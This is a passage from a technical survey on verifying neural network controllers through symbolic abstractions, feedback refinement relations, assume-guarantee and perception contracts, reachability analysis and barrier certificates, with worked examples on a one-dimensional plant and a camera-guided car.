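ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues divided an aircraft's positions and headings into cells to simplify the network, whereas symbolic control uses cells to simplify the plant. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) describes a method in which an engineer replaces the plant with a finite model, an algorithm computes a controller for the model, and a relation between the model and the plant allows that controller to be used on the plant. The resulting controller is correct by construction and needs no separate check, but a neural network that replaces it does.

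### A plant with five cells

For example, a plant might move once per time step according to x′ = x + u + w, where the action u is −1, 0 or 1 and the disturbance w is between −0.2 and 0.2. The finite model divides the line into cells of width 1. From the cell [1, 2) with u = 1, the next state is at least 1.8 and below 3.2, so the model gives this cell the three successors [1, 2), [2, 3) and [3, 4).

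Suppose x has to stay in [0, 5). The algorithm starts with the five cells in this range and deletes any cell where every action might lead outside the remaining set. It repeats this until nothing changes. In [0, 1), u = 0 might lead to [−1, 0), but u = 1 leads only to the first three cells. In [4, 5), u = −1 is safe by the same reasoning, and in the other cells u = 0 is safe. The algorithm therefore deletes nothing. The five cells form an invariant, and the list of safe actions in each cell is an automatically computed control envelope.

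The method can also fail to find a controller that exists. If x has to stay in [0, 2), a controller can keep it there by using u = 1 below 0.2, u = −1 from 1.8 upwards and u = 0 in between. But the algorithm deletes both cells, because every action in either of them might lead outside [0, 2). With cells of width 0.2, the algorithm finds this controller.

Large cells can also hide the plant's progress. With u = 1, the cell [1, 2) is one of its own successors, so the model includes a run that stays there forever. The real plant moves by at least 0.8 per step, so it leaves the cell within two steps. Cells no wider than 0.8 remove this loop.

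### Carrying the controller back

Let F₁(x, u) be the set of states the plant can reach from state x in one step under action u, and let F₂(c, u) be the set of successors of cell c under u in the model. Let Q be a relation that pairs every plant state with at least one cell. An action is available in a state or cell if it leads from there to at least one successor.

Q is an alternating simulation relation if, for every pair (x, c) in Q and every action u₂ available in c, there is an action u₁ available in x such that

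every x′ in F₁(x, u₁) is paired with at least one cell in F₂(c, u₂).

The plant has to match the action chosen in the model, and the model then has to match whatever the disturbance does to the plant, whereas an ordinary simulation matches steps in one direction only. *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (Calbert, Girard and Jungers, 2024) credits Alur and colleagues (1998) with proving that this two-way matching is enough to turn any controller for the model into one for the plant.

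Reissig and colleagues point out two practical problems. First, u₁ may depend on the exact state. In one of their examples, two plant states belong to the same cell but require opposite actions to follow the same step of the model, so a controller that receives only the cell can't work. Second, the controller may need memory. In another example, a plant state is paired with two cells that require different actions, and the right choice depends on how the plant reached that state. The controller then has to run the finite model alongside the plant, which can be hard because such a model can have millions of states and billions of transitions.

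A feedback refinement relation avoids both problems with stricter conditions. For every pair (x, c) in Q:

1. Every action available in c is also available in x.
2. If u is available in c and x′ is in F₁(x, u), then every cell paired with x′ is in F₂(c, u).

The plant now uses the same action as the model, and the model must include every cell the next state might be in. The concrete controller therefore only needs to find the cell containing the state and look up the action. Reissig and colleagues prove that this works for any specification on sequences of states and actions. They also prove the converse, that if every controller for the model can be connected to the plant in this way, Q must be a feedback refinement relation. Condition 1 prevents the blocking problem discussed earlier, because the controller never chooses an action for which the plant model has no next state.

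The example satisfies both conditions if Q pairs each x with the cell that contains it. In general, a program computes a set that is certain to contain all next states and adds every cell that this set touches as a possible successor. This gives a guarantee only at the sampling times, so the specification needs an extra margin to cover what happens between them.

### What a controller loses by reading only the cell

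Calbert and colleagues note that feedback refinement restricts the controller to one fixed action per cell. For the example plant, suppose u can be any real number. A controller that knows x exactly can choose u = 2.5 − x, which takes every state in [1, 2) into the same cell, between 2.3 and 2.7. With a fixed action, the possible next states span a length of 1.4, so they always touch at least two cells.

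*Memoryless concretization relation* (2024) defines a relation between the two extremes. The action may depend on the exact current state, but the controller doesn't have to track the model. This relation differs from alternating simulation only when cells overlap, so that a state can belong to more than one.

Measurement errors make cells overlap. If a sensor can be off by 0.1, the state 1.95 may appear to be in [1, 2) or [2, 3), and Q has to pair it with both. In the example, this overlap adds no successor cells. A reading in [1, 2) means the true state is between 0.9 and 2.1, so after u = 1 the next reading is between 1.6 and 3.4, which intersects the same three cells as before.

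The abstraction must account for measurement error in the current reading, not only in the next state. Reissig and colleagues give an example with two states, b and c, that the sensor can confuse. Action 1 leads from b to the target, and action 0 leads there from c. A controller that chooses its action from the reading always reaches the target in a model where readings are exact. On the actual plant, the sensor can keep reporting c as b, so that the controller keeps choosing action 1 and the plant never leaves c.

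A finite model often remains valid under larger disturbances than it was built for. The three successors of [1, 2) cover everything from 1 to 4, while the plant reaches only 1.8 to 3.2. The same model, and so the same controller, can be used for any w between −1 and 1. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) derives such bounds in general, which may vary with the state and the action.

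### Putting a network in the loop

A network that takes the cell number as its input has only finitely many possible inputs. For the five-cell plant, an engineer can run the network once for each cell and compare each output with the list of safe actions.

A network that reads x itself can give different outputs within one cell, so its whole output range over the cell matters. If u can be any real number, the plant is certain to stay in [0, 5) after starting in [k, k + 1) if

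0.2 − k ≤ u ≤ 3.8 − k.

For [4, 5), this means an output between −3.8 and −0.2. The network u = x − 4.8 outputs −0.3 at the centre of the cell, which is allowed. But at x = 4.95 it outputs 0.15, and the disturbance can then take the plant to 5.3, so a verifier has to bound the output over the whole cell. These bounds are linear, so standard network verifiers can check them with one query per cell.

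The check can also reject a safe network. The network u = 4.2 − x always takes the plant to a point between 4.0 and 4.4, but its output at x = 4 is 0.2, which is above the limit. The range check rejects it because the check doesn't account for the output being high only where x is low. Checking x + u instead of u removes the false alarm, and the condition is still linear.

Some methods use the cells during training or design. *NNSynth* (2021) trains a network, evaluates it at the centre of each cell and builds a finite model around those actions. The trained network has no guarantee and only guides the search for the final controller. *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (2021) keeps the network as the controller. It divides all piecewise affine controllers into groups and uses a finite model covering them to find which groups are safe in each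 cell. Training then adjusts the weights so that the network's affine functions in each cell belong to a safe group.

### A network plus a table of its errors

A controller computed on a finite model is a large table. In *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023) compress it with a network that scores every action and picks the highest-scoring one. They train the network on the whole table, counting every safe action in a cell as correct. They then run it on every cell for which the controller has a safe action, and store the cells where it picks an unsafe action in a smaller table, along with safe actions for them. The deployed controller consults this smaller table first and uses the network everywhere else. It achieves the specification from the same cells as the original controller.

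ACAS Xu also replaced a table with networks, but it has no second table to correct the networks' mistakes. Majumdar and colleagues can find every mistake their network makes because its inputs are the cells of a finite abstraction.

| System | Original table | Network | Cells where the network is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car, 2 state variables | 275 MB | 1.2 MB | 0.002% |
| Car, 3 state variables | 465 MB | 1.1 MB | 0.2% |
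| Car, 4 state variables | 2.2 GB | 1.4 MB | 3.6% |
| Car, 5 state variables | 47 GB | 1.5 MB | 0.45% |

For the largest car, the network takes up about 1/32,000 of the memory of the original table. This probably overstates the saving, because the paper describes the compressed figures as the memory of the network alone, without the exceptions. If the exceptions took as much space per cell as in the original table, 0.45% of 47 GB would be about 212 MB, reducing the saving to roughly 220-fold. Storing one safe action per exceptional cell would take much less. Whether the controller fits on a microcontroller with a few megabytes of memory depends on the combined size of the network and the exceptions.

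The guarantee also depends on the finite model being correct. Majumdar and colleagues built their models from sampled trajectories, so the models are correct only with a stated confidence. Checking the network on every cell can't make up for a transition that the sampling missed.

### Choosing a network size

Ferlez and Shoukry (2021), in *Assured Neural Network Architectures for Control and Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, show how to determine before training whether a ReLU network of a chosen size could meet the specification. They assume that a suitable controller exists and that a bound on its slope is known, but the controller itself can be unknown.

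A network can only approximate this controller, so each step may take the plant to a slightly different state. An ordinary simulation relation gives no guarantee about that state, because the original controller might never have reached it. Ferlez and Shoukry therefore define abstract disturbance simulation. They add a transition to every state within δ of a real next state, and require the specification to simulate this enlarged system, with related states at most δ apart. For δ = 0 this is an ordinary simulation. A controller that meets this condition for a positive δ tolerates some approximation error, provided that it also steers the plant away from the edge of the region under study.

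Their theorem then gives a sufficient number of affine pieces for each output:

n! · ⌈E/η + 2⌉ⁿ

Here n is the number of state variables, E is the longest side of the region, η is a grid spacing, and the brackets mean rounding up. The permitted spacing is proportional to δ and gets smaller for steeper controllers. If the region is 40 grid steps wide, two state variables need 3,528 pieces and five need 15.7 billion.

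A smaller network may still work, because the bound is sufficient but not necessary. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them, so the trained network still has to be checked separately.

### Networks as models of the plant

A network can also serve as the simplified plant. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) replaces a differential equation x′ = f(x) with x′ = N(x) + d, where N is a ReLU network and d is any disturbance of size at most ε. If f and N differ by at most ε everywhere in the region of interest, every motion of the original system in that region is also a motion of the new one. The original system is therefore safe if the new one is, but the new system may reach unsafe states that the original cannot.

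For example, let f(x) = −x² for x between 0 and 1. The network

N(x) = −0.5·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

has two affine pieces and is never more than 0.0625 away from f. A hybrid system with two modes, one for each piece, and a disturbance of up to 0.0625 therefore includes all the original motions. Tools for hybrid systems with affine dynamics can analyse it.

The idea resembles the simulation-gap functions of Sangeerth and colleagues, but the error bound here is proved. After the network is trained on sampled points, an SMT solver searches the whole region for a point where the error exceeds the bound. If it finds one, that point and others near it are added to the training data, and the training and search are repeated. This requires a formula for f, so the method doesn't work for a simulator with unknown equations. The equation also has no control input, so a controller has to be part of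 f.

Abate and colleagues report results comparable to those of Flow\*, an established tool for nonlinear systems. Their method also handled systems whose rate of change can vary infinitely steeply, which Flow\* can't analyse. Training determines the shapes of the network's pieces, so the network may need fewer pieces than a regular grid. Having fewer pieces matters because, according to Abate and colleagues, tools for hybrid systems rarely cope with more than about a hundred modes.

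### Extracting a finite controller from a network

Networks with memory, unlike the feed-forward networks considered so far, can behave like finite-state machines. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) extracts such machines from trained networks and proves them correct. In its symbolic tasks, the controller moves around an unbounded grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. It learns from recordings of an expert program that omit the program's internal state.

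One extraction method runs the network on random inputs, groups nearby values of its memory into states and records the transitions between them. If the groups lead to contradictory transitions, the method starts again with a smaller distance for grouping values. The other method uses networks whose memory is a list of probabilities over states. Further training pushes these probabilities towards 0 and 1, and the extracted machine keeps only the most likely transitions.

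Papazov and colleagues proved that eight extracted controllers are equivalent to their experts. The controllers cover binary and decimal arithmetic and a universal program that simulates any Turing machine on binary inputs. Each proof relates the controller's states to phases of the expert's algorithm and shows that every step preserves the relation, much as in a simulation proof. The AI model GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, the researchers verified the arguments, and programs checked the finite parts.

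Testing could not have replaced these proofs. Some networks trained on numbers of at most three digits performed more than 50 million correct steps in a row when adding two 5,000-digit numbers. But the paper also constructs a 14-state controller that reproduces every binary addition of up to three digits and stops too early on longer inputs. The paper proves that no algorithm can calculate, for every pair of grid controllers, an input length up to which testing would be enough.

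A proof about the extracted machine applies to the network only under a further assumption. For the first method, the assumption is that every future run of the network will fit the extracted graph. In one experiment, the graph stopped changing after 23 runs, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that no later run would change it.

The second method requires the network's memory to stay close to an exact state at every step. For example, if the exact state is (1, 0) and the actual memory is (0.99, 0.01), the total deviation is 0.02. If the right action's score in the exact state is at least 0.5 higher than any other action's, the deviation can reduce that margin by at most 0.02 and rounding by a little more, so the network still picks the right action. This assumes that the deviation stays this small in every run, however long. Whether it does depends on whether deviations shrink or grow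 from step to step, as with the errors between a network and an MPC.

These results don't concern physical plants, which have disturbances and sensor errors. However, a plant with a finite model avoids the obstacle to testing that the unlimited grid presents. If the cells and the controller's states are both finite in number, a program can check every combination of the two, though the assumption connecting the machine to the network is still needed.

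### The number of cells

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as does the number of boxes in the Segway check. The largest car model in the table has about 250 million cells. Storing the transitions takes even more space. On a coarser grid with 31 million cell-action pairs, the transitions for this car needed 364 GB, but the computers had only 100 GB of memory.

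Majumdar and colleagues also compressed these transitions. A network predicts a box around the successors of each combination, and they widen every box by the largest errors found over all combinations. The resulting model has about 53% more transitions but loses none of the real ones. The networks for forward and backward steps together take only 488 kB. But the method is slow because it still visits every combination. Computing the networks took about 50 hours, and finding the controller took another five.

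Meyer and Dimarogonas (2017), in *Compositional abstraction refinement for control synthesis*, reduce the number of cells. The specification is a sequence of large cells that the plant must visit. The algorithm works backwards through the sequence and splits only the cells that are too large for it to find a controller. They also divide the plant into subsystems, each with its own finite model built on the assumption that the other subsystems meet their targets. They demonstrate the method on heating in an eight-room building. With ten temperature intervals per room, a single model would have 100 million cells, whereas eight models covering three rooms each would have 8,000 in total. However, each model treats the rooms it leaves out as disturbances, so the algorithm may fail to find a controller that exists.

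Other methods exploit the structure of the plant. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* uses its one-sided relation to carry controllers back to the plant for specifications that remain true when outputs get smaller, such as an upper limit on temperature. *Scalable and Approximation-free Symbolic Control for Unknown Euler-Lagrange Systems* (2025) covers a broad class of mechanical systems, including robot arms. It builds the finite model for a simpler substitute system, so the number of cells depends on the substitute. The guarantee also needs a proof that the real machine follows the substitute closely enough. *CSymPlan* (2026) applies feedback refinement to robot arms with many joints.

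If the plant's equations are unknown, the finite model has to be built from data. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, identifies two difficulties: constructing the model, and proving that it is related to the plant when the required conditions contain the unknown equations.

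## Contracts between a learned component and the rest of the system

In most of the checks described so far, the controller receives the true state of the plant. In a car that steers by camera, a perception network estimates the state from images and the controller acts on the estimate. No formula describes what an image of a road contains, so a solver can't check such a network against a specification over all possible images. Assume-guarantee contracts split the safety proof so that this difficulty affects only one component.

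### Assumptions, guarantees and refinement

An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours. A component satisfies the contract if all its behaviours in A are also in G. For example, a contract for a perception network might assume daylight and guarantee an error of at most 0.2 metres.

This contract allows any error at night. Its saturated form makes that explicit by adding every behaviour outside A to G, so that the guarantee becomes "the error is at most 0.2 metres, or it is night". Exactly the same components satisfy both forms. Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, give the standard definitions for saturated contracts:

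- Refinement: (A₂, G₂) refines (A₁, G₁) if A₂ ⊇ A₁ and G₂ ⊆ G₁. The refining contract assumes no more and guarantees no less, so every component that satisfies it also satisfies the original.
- Composition: two contracts combine into one with the guarantee G₁ ∩ G₂ and the assumption (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ not(G₁ ∩ G₂).

Suppose another network works at any hour, with an error of at most 0.2 metres by day and 1 metre by night. Its contract refines the daylight contract. Without saturation, the refinement check would fail because G₁ would exclude a 1-metre error at night, which the daylight contract was not meant to forbid.

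### A car with a camera

The car on a line can serve as an example again. Its position p now has to stay above 0 and at most 50, and its controller receives a camera-based reading q instead of p. Each component has a contract for one control cycle:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception network | daylight and 0 < p ≤ 50 | q is within 0.2 of p |
| Controller | 0 < p ≤ 50 and q is within 0.2 of p | 0 < p + 0.5v ≤ 50 |
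| Plant | 0 < p ≤ 50, 0 < p + 0.5v ≤ 50, and the next cycle starts within half a second | 0 < p ≤ 50 up to and including the start of the next cycle |

The controller v = 0.2 − q satisfies its contract. If e = q − p is the sensing error, then

p + 0.5v = 0.5p + 0.1 − 0.5e,

which is between 0.5p and 0.5p + 0.2, so it is positive and at most 25.2. A neural controller g could take its place. A solver would then look for p and q that meet the controller's assumption but make p + 0.5g(q) fall outside the permitted range. These conditions are all linear and involve no images.

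Composing the perception and controller contracts removes the assumption about the sensing error, so the pair needs only daylight and 0 < p ≤ 50. When a behaviour meets these conditions and q is within 0.2 of p, both components' assumptions hold. If q is not within 0.2 of p, the behaviour violates the perception network's guarantee and therefore belongs to not(G₁ ∩ G₂). The composite assumption includes both cases.

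The plant's contract then implies that if p is in range at the start of one cycle, it is in range at the start of the next. By induction, a car that starts in range stays there as long as there is daylight and the controller runs on time.

An engineer can divide the controller's task further with a robustness contract, a term Naik and Nuzzo introduced for neural components. Such a contract limits how much the output may change when the input changes by a given amount. Here, an error of 0.2 in q changes v by at most 0.2, so p + 0.5v changes by at most 0.1. The engineer then only needs to check the controller with exact sensing against the stricter condition 0.1 < p + 0.5v ≤ 49.9.

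### Replacing a component

If the query included the camera network, engineers would have to recheck the controller for every new network. With contracts, they can install a network whose estimates are accurate to 0.1 metres at any hour without rechecking anything else, because its contract refines the old one.

A network that is accurate to 0.1 metres only up to a distance of 30 metres doesn't qualify, because it relies on a stronger assumption. The controller v = 0.2 − q would keep the car below 30 metres if it started below that distance, but the controller's contract guarantees only that the car stays below 50 metres. Someone would have to prove a stronger contract for the controller before this network could be used.

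Separate proofs require this loss of detail. As Kanno and colleagues point out, each subsystem has to treat the behaviour of the others as uncertain, and the results become more conservative as the system is divided into more subsystems.

### Circular assumptions

In the example, the perception network relies on the plant to keep p in range, the plant relies on the controller, and the controller relies on the perception network. This circularity is harmless because the plant's guarantee holds at the start of the next cycle, when the perception network needs it.

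Without such an order in time, components can fail together. Suppose two cars each guarantee to stay in their lane, assuming the other does. If both leave their lanes, both assumptions are false, so both cars satisfy their contracts.

Kanno and colleagues prove exactly when contracts about complete runs combine correctly. Every behaviour that meets a subsystem's own requirement must also meet what its neighbours assume about it. And if an arrow is drawn from one subsystem to another whenever the first can violate the second's assumption, the arrows must not form a cycle. The two cars form a cycle because each can violate the other's assumption. The condition depends only on the contracts, so it can't reflect the fact that a controller's guarantee lasts one step longer than its assumption, as the plant's does in the example. They demonstrate the result on a simulated network of water tanks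 with no trained component.

### When an assumption is false

Suppose the sensing error rises to 0.3 at dusk. At p = 0.05 the network may report 0.35, so the controller sets v = −0.15 and the car reaches zero after a third of a second. Every component has still satisfied its contract, because the perception network's assumption of daylight was false, which made the controller's assumption false, which in turn made the plant's false.

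A light sensor could detect dusk. But the car uses the network because it has no other measurement of p, so no simple monitor can check whether q is within 0.2 of p.

Zheng and colleagues recommend that a learned component report "unknown" when its assumptions fail or its uncertainty is too high. They also want the interface to state units, uncertainty and how long an output is valid. The validity time matters because a reading that is 0.15 seconds old adds another 0.3 metres of error if the car is moving at 2 metres per second. An "unknown" is useful only if the rest of the system has a safe response to it. The car on a line can respond by stopping, but a real car needs room to brake.

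### Contracts for perception

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois specifies a vision system by the errors it may make, not by what its images contain. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) describes a function M that maps each true state and environment to a set of possible estimates. If this set always includes the network's estimate, every execution of the real system is also possible in an abstract system where M replaces the camera and network. The real system then refines the abstract one, which an engineer can analyse without images. Choosing M is difficult because an M that allows every conceivable estimate covers any network but makes safety impossible to prove, while one that returns exactly the network's estimate is as hard to analyse as the network.

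*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a perception contract as a map M from each true state x to a set of estimates M(x) that meets two conditions. Conformance means that the network's estimate is always in M(x). Correctness means that the system is safe whichever estimates from M(x) the controller receives. Conventional tools can analyze correctness, but conformance has to be estimated from samples.

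They represent M(x) as a ball whose centre and radius depend on x, and fit both to simulated data. If a fraction p̂ of n samples lies inside the ball, then with confidence 1 − δ the true fraction is at least

p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For a gap of 0.01 and a confidence of 99.9%, this requires about 34,500 samples.

### Landing an aircraft by camera

Li and colleagues applied the method to a simulated aircraft that starts its approach 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point, at a height of 120 metres. A neural network finds key points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay within a series of shrinking boxes along the approach. Li and colleagues varied the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

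The algorithm fits a contract and computes every position the aircraft could reach with estimates the contract allows. If some of these positions are outside the boxes, it splits the set of starting states, removes lighting conditions in which the estimates are poor, and fits a new contract. If all the positions the aircraft could reach at some moment are outside the boxes, it reports a counterexample.

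After 12 rounds, the algorithm had a set of lighting conditions for which the contract implied a safe landing. The contract contained 92.4% of about 40,000 sampled estimates. The algorithm removed some conditions with normal ambient light, in which glare from the sun hid the runway's key points. It kept some darker conditions in which the sun made up for the weak ambient light.

All 30 random test landings under the remaining conditions were safe, while 8 of 10 under the removed conditions failed. From another set of starting positions, the algorithm found a counterexample, and all 30 simulations of it failed.

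The safety proof, however, requires every estimate to lie inside the contract. In the 30 safe landings, 29,590 of about 30,000 estimates were inside it, and an average of 14 per landing were not. One landing also left the region computed by the analysis, though it stayed within the boxes. The aircraft evidently tolerates occasional bad estimates, but the proof doesn't account for this, and 30 successes are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. The sampling formula is also valid only if the contract is chosen before the samples are drawn, but the algorithm fits the contract to those samples. A fresh test set would fix this, but only for lighting and positions distributed as in the simulation. Li and colleagues list changes in that distribution as a limitation.

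### Acting on the worst plausible state

A perception contract gives the possible estimates for a known state, but a running controller has only the estimate. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) therefore reverse the contract in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. They infer the set of states that could have produced an estimate y, and the controller acts as if the car were in the riskiest of those states. For the car on a line, if the estimate were 0.35 with an error of up to 0.3, the controller would act as if p were 0.05.

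They prove that this keeps the car inside its invariant if the inferred set always contains the true state and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. In practice, the set comes from a second neural network trained on 5,000 pairs of states and estimates.

They tested the method in a driving simulator, on 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. The car had to stay in its lane and keep clear of the car in front:

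| Source of the estimates | Safe scenarios out of 54 |
| --- | --- |
| Perfect perception | 54 |
| Trained vision networks | 9 |
| Trained vision networks with correction | 42 |

The vision networks alone were safe only in clear weather. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and lengthened those trips by 2.8% on average. In the logs of the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the inferred set, so the proof's assumption was false. This happened 8.8% of the time on separate test data. It presumably happened in some of the 33 corrected scenarios too, without causing an accident.

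### Deriving the assumption from the other components

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, calculate what a perception network must guarantee, without analysing the network itself. They start from a finite model of the controller and plant and mark the states that violate the safety property. They also mark each state from which the model may reach a violation before the network can give another estimate. They then forbid every estimate that could lead to a marked state. This gives the weakest assumption, meaning that the system is safe with a given network if and only if the network satisfies it.

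One example is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway and its heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of its direction. Each estimate falls into one of three ranges, so the network has nine possible outputs. When the aircraft is far to the right and pointing right, the assumption permits only the three outputs that make the controller turn left, including one that wrongly places the aircraft near the centre line.

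This condition is much easier to satisfy than accuracy. The paper reports the network's error rates on 11,108 images. If the errors in distance and heading are independent, as in its model, both estimates fall in the correct range only 31% of the time in this state, but the output is acceptable 74% of the time, which is still far from a guarantee.

Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also derive an assumption about the sequence of estimates alone, which a monitor can check during operation. The assumption has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of controller and plant. When the distance is divided into 101 ranges, the assumption has 301 states and takes 82 seconds to compute. The monitored model is always safe, but the probability that the monitor aborts the run approaches 1 as the run gets longer. In the model nothing happens after an abort, much as a failed test removes a run from a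 hybrid program, but a real aircraft would still have to come to a stop safely.

### Contracts between layers of control

Many robots divide control between a planner, which sets a new target at regular intervals, and a faster controller that follows it. A contract between the two has to relate a sequence of planned points to a continuous motion. Mazo and colleagues do this with pairs of maps. One map, the sampler, turns a motion into a sequence of points, and its inverse turns a sequence into the set of all motions that pass within ε of the points and stay within δ of the straight lines between them. The inverse converts a planner's guarantee about points into a guarantee about motions. The layers in their vehicle example are based on conventional models.

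In May 2026, Takayama, Iovine and colleagues (2026), in *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement*, proposed contracts that treat safety and liveness differently:

- The planner assumes that its predictions of the next sampled state are wrong by at most ε_E. It guarantees that the target never changes by more than a fixed amount per step, and that the sampled state converges to within some distance of the goal. This distance depends on ε_E.
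- The low-level controller assumes bounded disturbances and guarantees that the plant always respects its limits. If the target also changes by no more than the fixed amount, it guarantees to be close to the target by the end of each planning period.

Safety depends only on the low-level controller. It contains a reference governor, which moves the plant's setpoint gradually towards the planner's target. The governor moves the setpoint more slowly as the safety margin shrinks and holds it still when the margin is zero. The plant then settles until the margin is positive again and the setpoint can move. The plant therefore stays inside an invariant set whatever the planner commands.

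Liveness depends on both the planner and the low-level controller, and each layer's guarantee must imply the other's assumption. The planner limits its target changes, which lets the low-level controller guarantee good tracking. Good tracking keeps the prediction error below ε_E, so the planner's guarantee of convergence applies. The argument is not circular because the planner limits its target changes unconditionally. The planning period must also be long enough for the low-level controller to settle. A controller that refines a control envelope can still fail to make progress, but here convergence is one of the guarantees.

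Takayama and colleagues define liveness as staying near the goal at every moment from some time onward, but their proof covers only the sampling times. Adding a bound on movement between samples would close this gap.

A simulation applied the framework to a battery and a supercapacitor that share an electrical bus. The planner is an MPC that runs every 0.5 seconds, which is longer than the calculated settling time of 0.43 seconds. The voltage stayed between 400.0 and 400.3 volts, within its limits of 380 and 420, and the battery reached its target charge after about 3.8 seconds.

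The simulation contains no trained network. But since the safety guarantee holds for any sequence of targets, a neural planner could replace the MPC without a new safety proof. To recover liveness, an engineer would have to prove that the network limits its target changes and still converges when its predictions are wrong by up to ε_E.

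## Comparison with reachability analysis, certificates and runtime enforcement

Engineers can also make neural controllers safe without comparing them with a control envelope. They can compute where the closed loop can go within a time limit, find a function that proves safety or stability, or check each action while the system runs.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis starts from a set of initial states and computes a set that contains every state the loop can be in after one step, then two, and so on up to a time limit. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe up to that limit. The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones, so if one of them contains an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive.

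The car on a line shows how the sets become too large. Suppose the controller v = −p runs exactly every half second and the car starts between 1 and 2. The car halves its position in each cycle, so it is between 0.5 and 1 after one cycle and between 0.25 and 0.5 after two. A tool that bounds the controller and the plant separately uses only the fact that v is between −2 and −1, so it has to allow for combinations such as p = 1 with v = −2. Its range is 0 to 1.5 after one cycle and −0.75 to 1.5 after two. A tool that keeps track of the relation v = −p gets the exact ranges.

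Keeping track of such relations takes a lot of computation. According to *Closing the Loop*, tools that carry sets forward step by step lose too much precision, while tools that encode the whole loop as a mixed-integer program don't scale to large networks. The paper, from September 2026, presents a branch-and-bound method called CLIPPER, which unrolls the loop into one graph, with a copy of the network and the plant for every time step, and encloses each nonlinear function between linear ones. If the resulting bounds are too loose, it splits the problem in two, either on whether a neuron is on or off or by dividing the range of a state variable at any time step. In two tests with a fixed number of subproblems, dividing states in the middle of a run reduced the volume of the final set by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7, compared with dividing only the initial states.

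*Closing the Loop* compares six tools on 12 problems from the 2025 reachability competition for neural control systems. Four of the specifications are false in the versions tested. CLIPPER proved six of the other eight, the established tool CORA proved five, and no other tool proved more than three. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on three problems with turning vehicles, probably because CORA's sets can be slanted, while CLIPPER's are axis-aligned boxes. No tool solved the quadrotor problem, which has 12 state variables, or the spacecraft docking problem.

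These are the paper's own runs, not official competition results. They also approximate each differential equation with the Euler method, which made braking cars travel too far in the highway simulator. A proof therefore covers only the simplified plant, and only at the sampled times.

An engineer can start a reachability analysis with just the plant's equations, the initial states and the network. The analysis follows what the network does, so it can accept a network that violates a cautious envelope but keeps the system safe. It can also prove that the system reaches a goal by a deadline, which an ordinary envelope doesn't guarantee.

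### Reachability tools on the cruise control network

Teuber and colleagues tried four tools from the 2022 competition on their cruise control problem. They gave each tool only 0.009% of the states that N³V covers and tried between 4 and 12 configurations. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, a single control cycle. JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR gave no conclusive result. N³V took 124 seconds to prove safety for unlimited time.

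The comparison isn't quite like for like. According to the text, the reachability tools analysed the original, unsafe network, but the 124 seconds and the positive result are for the retrained one. N³V's proof also leaves out the small region where an emergency brake must take over.

Teuber and colleagues then tried to get a guarantee with no time limit from NNV by showing that no run leaves the invariant. The invariant has a curved edge, and NNV accepts only linear conditions, so the starting set can only approximate the invariant. A slightly larger set includes states where a crash is unavoidable, so the proof always fails. A slightly smaller set omits the states near the edge, where the network is most likely to make a mistake. With one choice of settings, NNV reported the retrained network as verified for gaps between 2 and 3, but it also reported the original network as verified, even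 though that network has known counterexamples.

Reachability tools have become much faster since then. On the competition's own cruise control problem, which has six state variables, CLIPPER proved safety for 50 steps in half a second. That problem has a different plant and a limited set of starting states, so the times aren't comparable with N³V's. But the slowness of reachability tools is no longer a good argument for refinement checking. The better argument is their limited time horizon, since a proof for 50 steps doesn't cover later steps.

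A reachability analysis can sometimes remove its own time limit, as ReachECO's did for cruise control when the set of reachable states stopped growing.

### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A certificate is a function of the state that proves something about every run without following the runs. Let g(x) be the state that follows x when the network controls the plant. A barrier certificate for safety is a function h such that

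- h(x) > 0 for every initial state,
- h(x) ≤ 0 for every unsafe state, and
- if h(x) > 0, then h(g(x)) > 0.

By induction, h stays positive at every step, so the system is never unsafe at these steps. For continuous motion, a condition on the derivative of h keeps h positive between steps as well.

The states with h(x) > 0 form an invariant, so the invariant in a refinement proof is a certificate. For cruise control, h = 2Bp − v² is positive exactly when the car has enough room to stop closing in on the car ahead by braking fully. The envelope's proof shows that every permitted action keeps h positive, so the same certificate works for every network that refines the envelope.

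A certificate made for one network can require less than the refinement check. Suppose a network never lets the closing speed exceed 20 if it starts below 20, but would brake too weakly at 60. The refinement check rejects this network because the envelope allows a closing speed of 60. A certificate for the network can exclude closing speeds above 20 and prove it safe.

A Lyapunov certificate proves stability. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* gives the conditions on a Lyapunov function V for a target state x* and closed-loop dynamics g: V(x*) = 0, and both V(x) > 0 and V(g(x)) < V(x) for every other x. The loop also has to stay in the region where these conditions hold.

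A stable controller can be unsafe. If the controller v = −3p runs exactly every half second, the car moves from 1 to −0.5, then to 0.25, and so on. The function V = p² falls by three quarters in each cycle, which proves that the car converges to zero, but the car violates the safety condition p > 0 in the first cycle.

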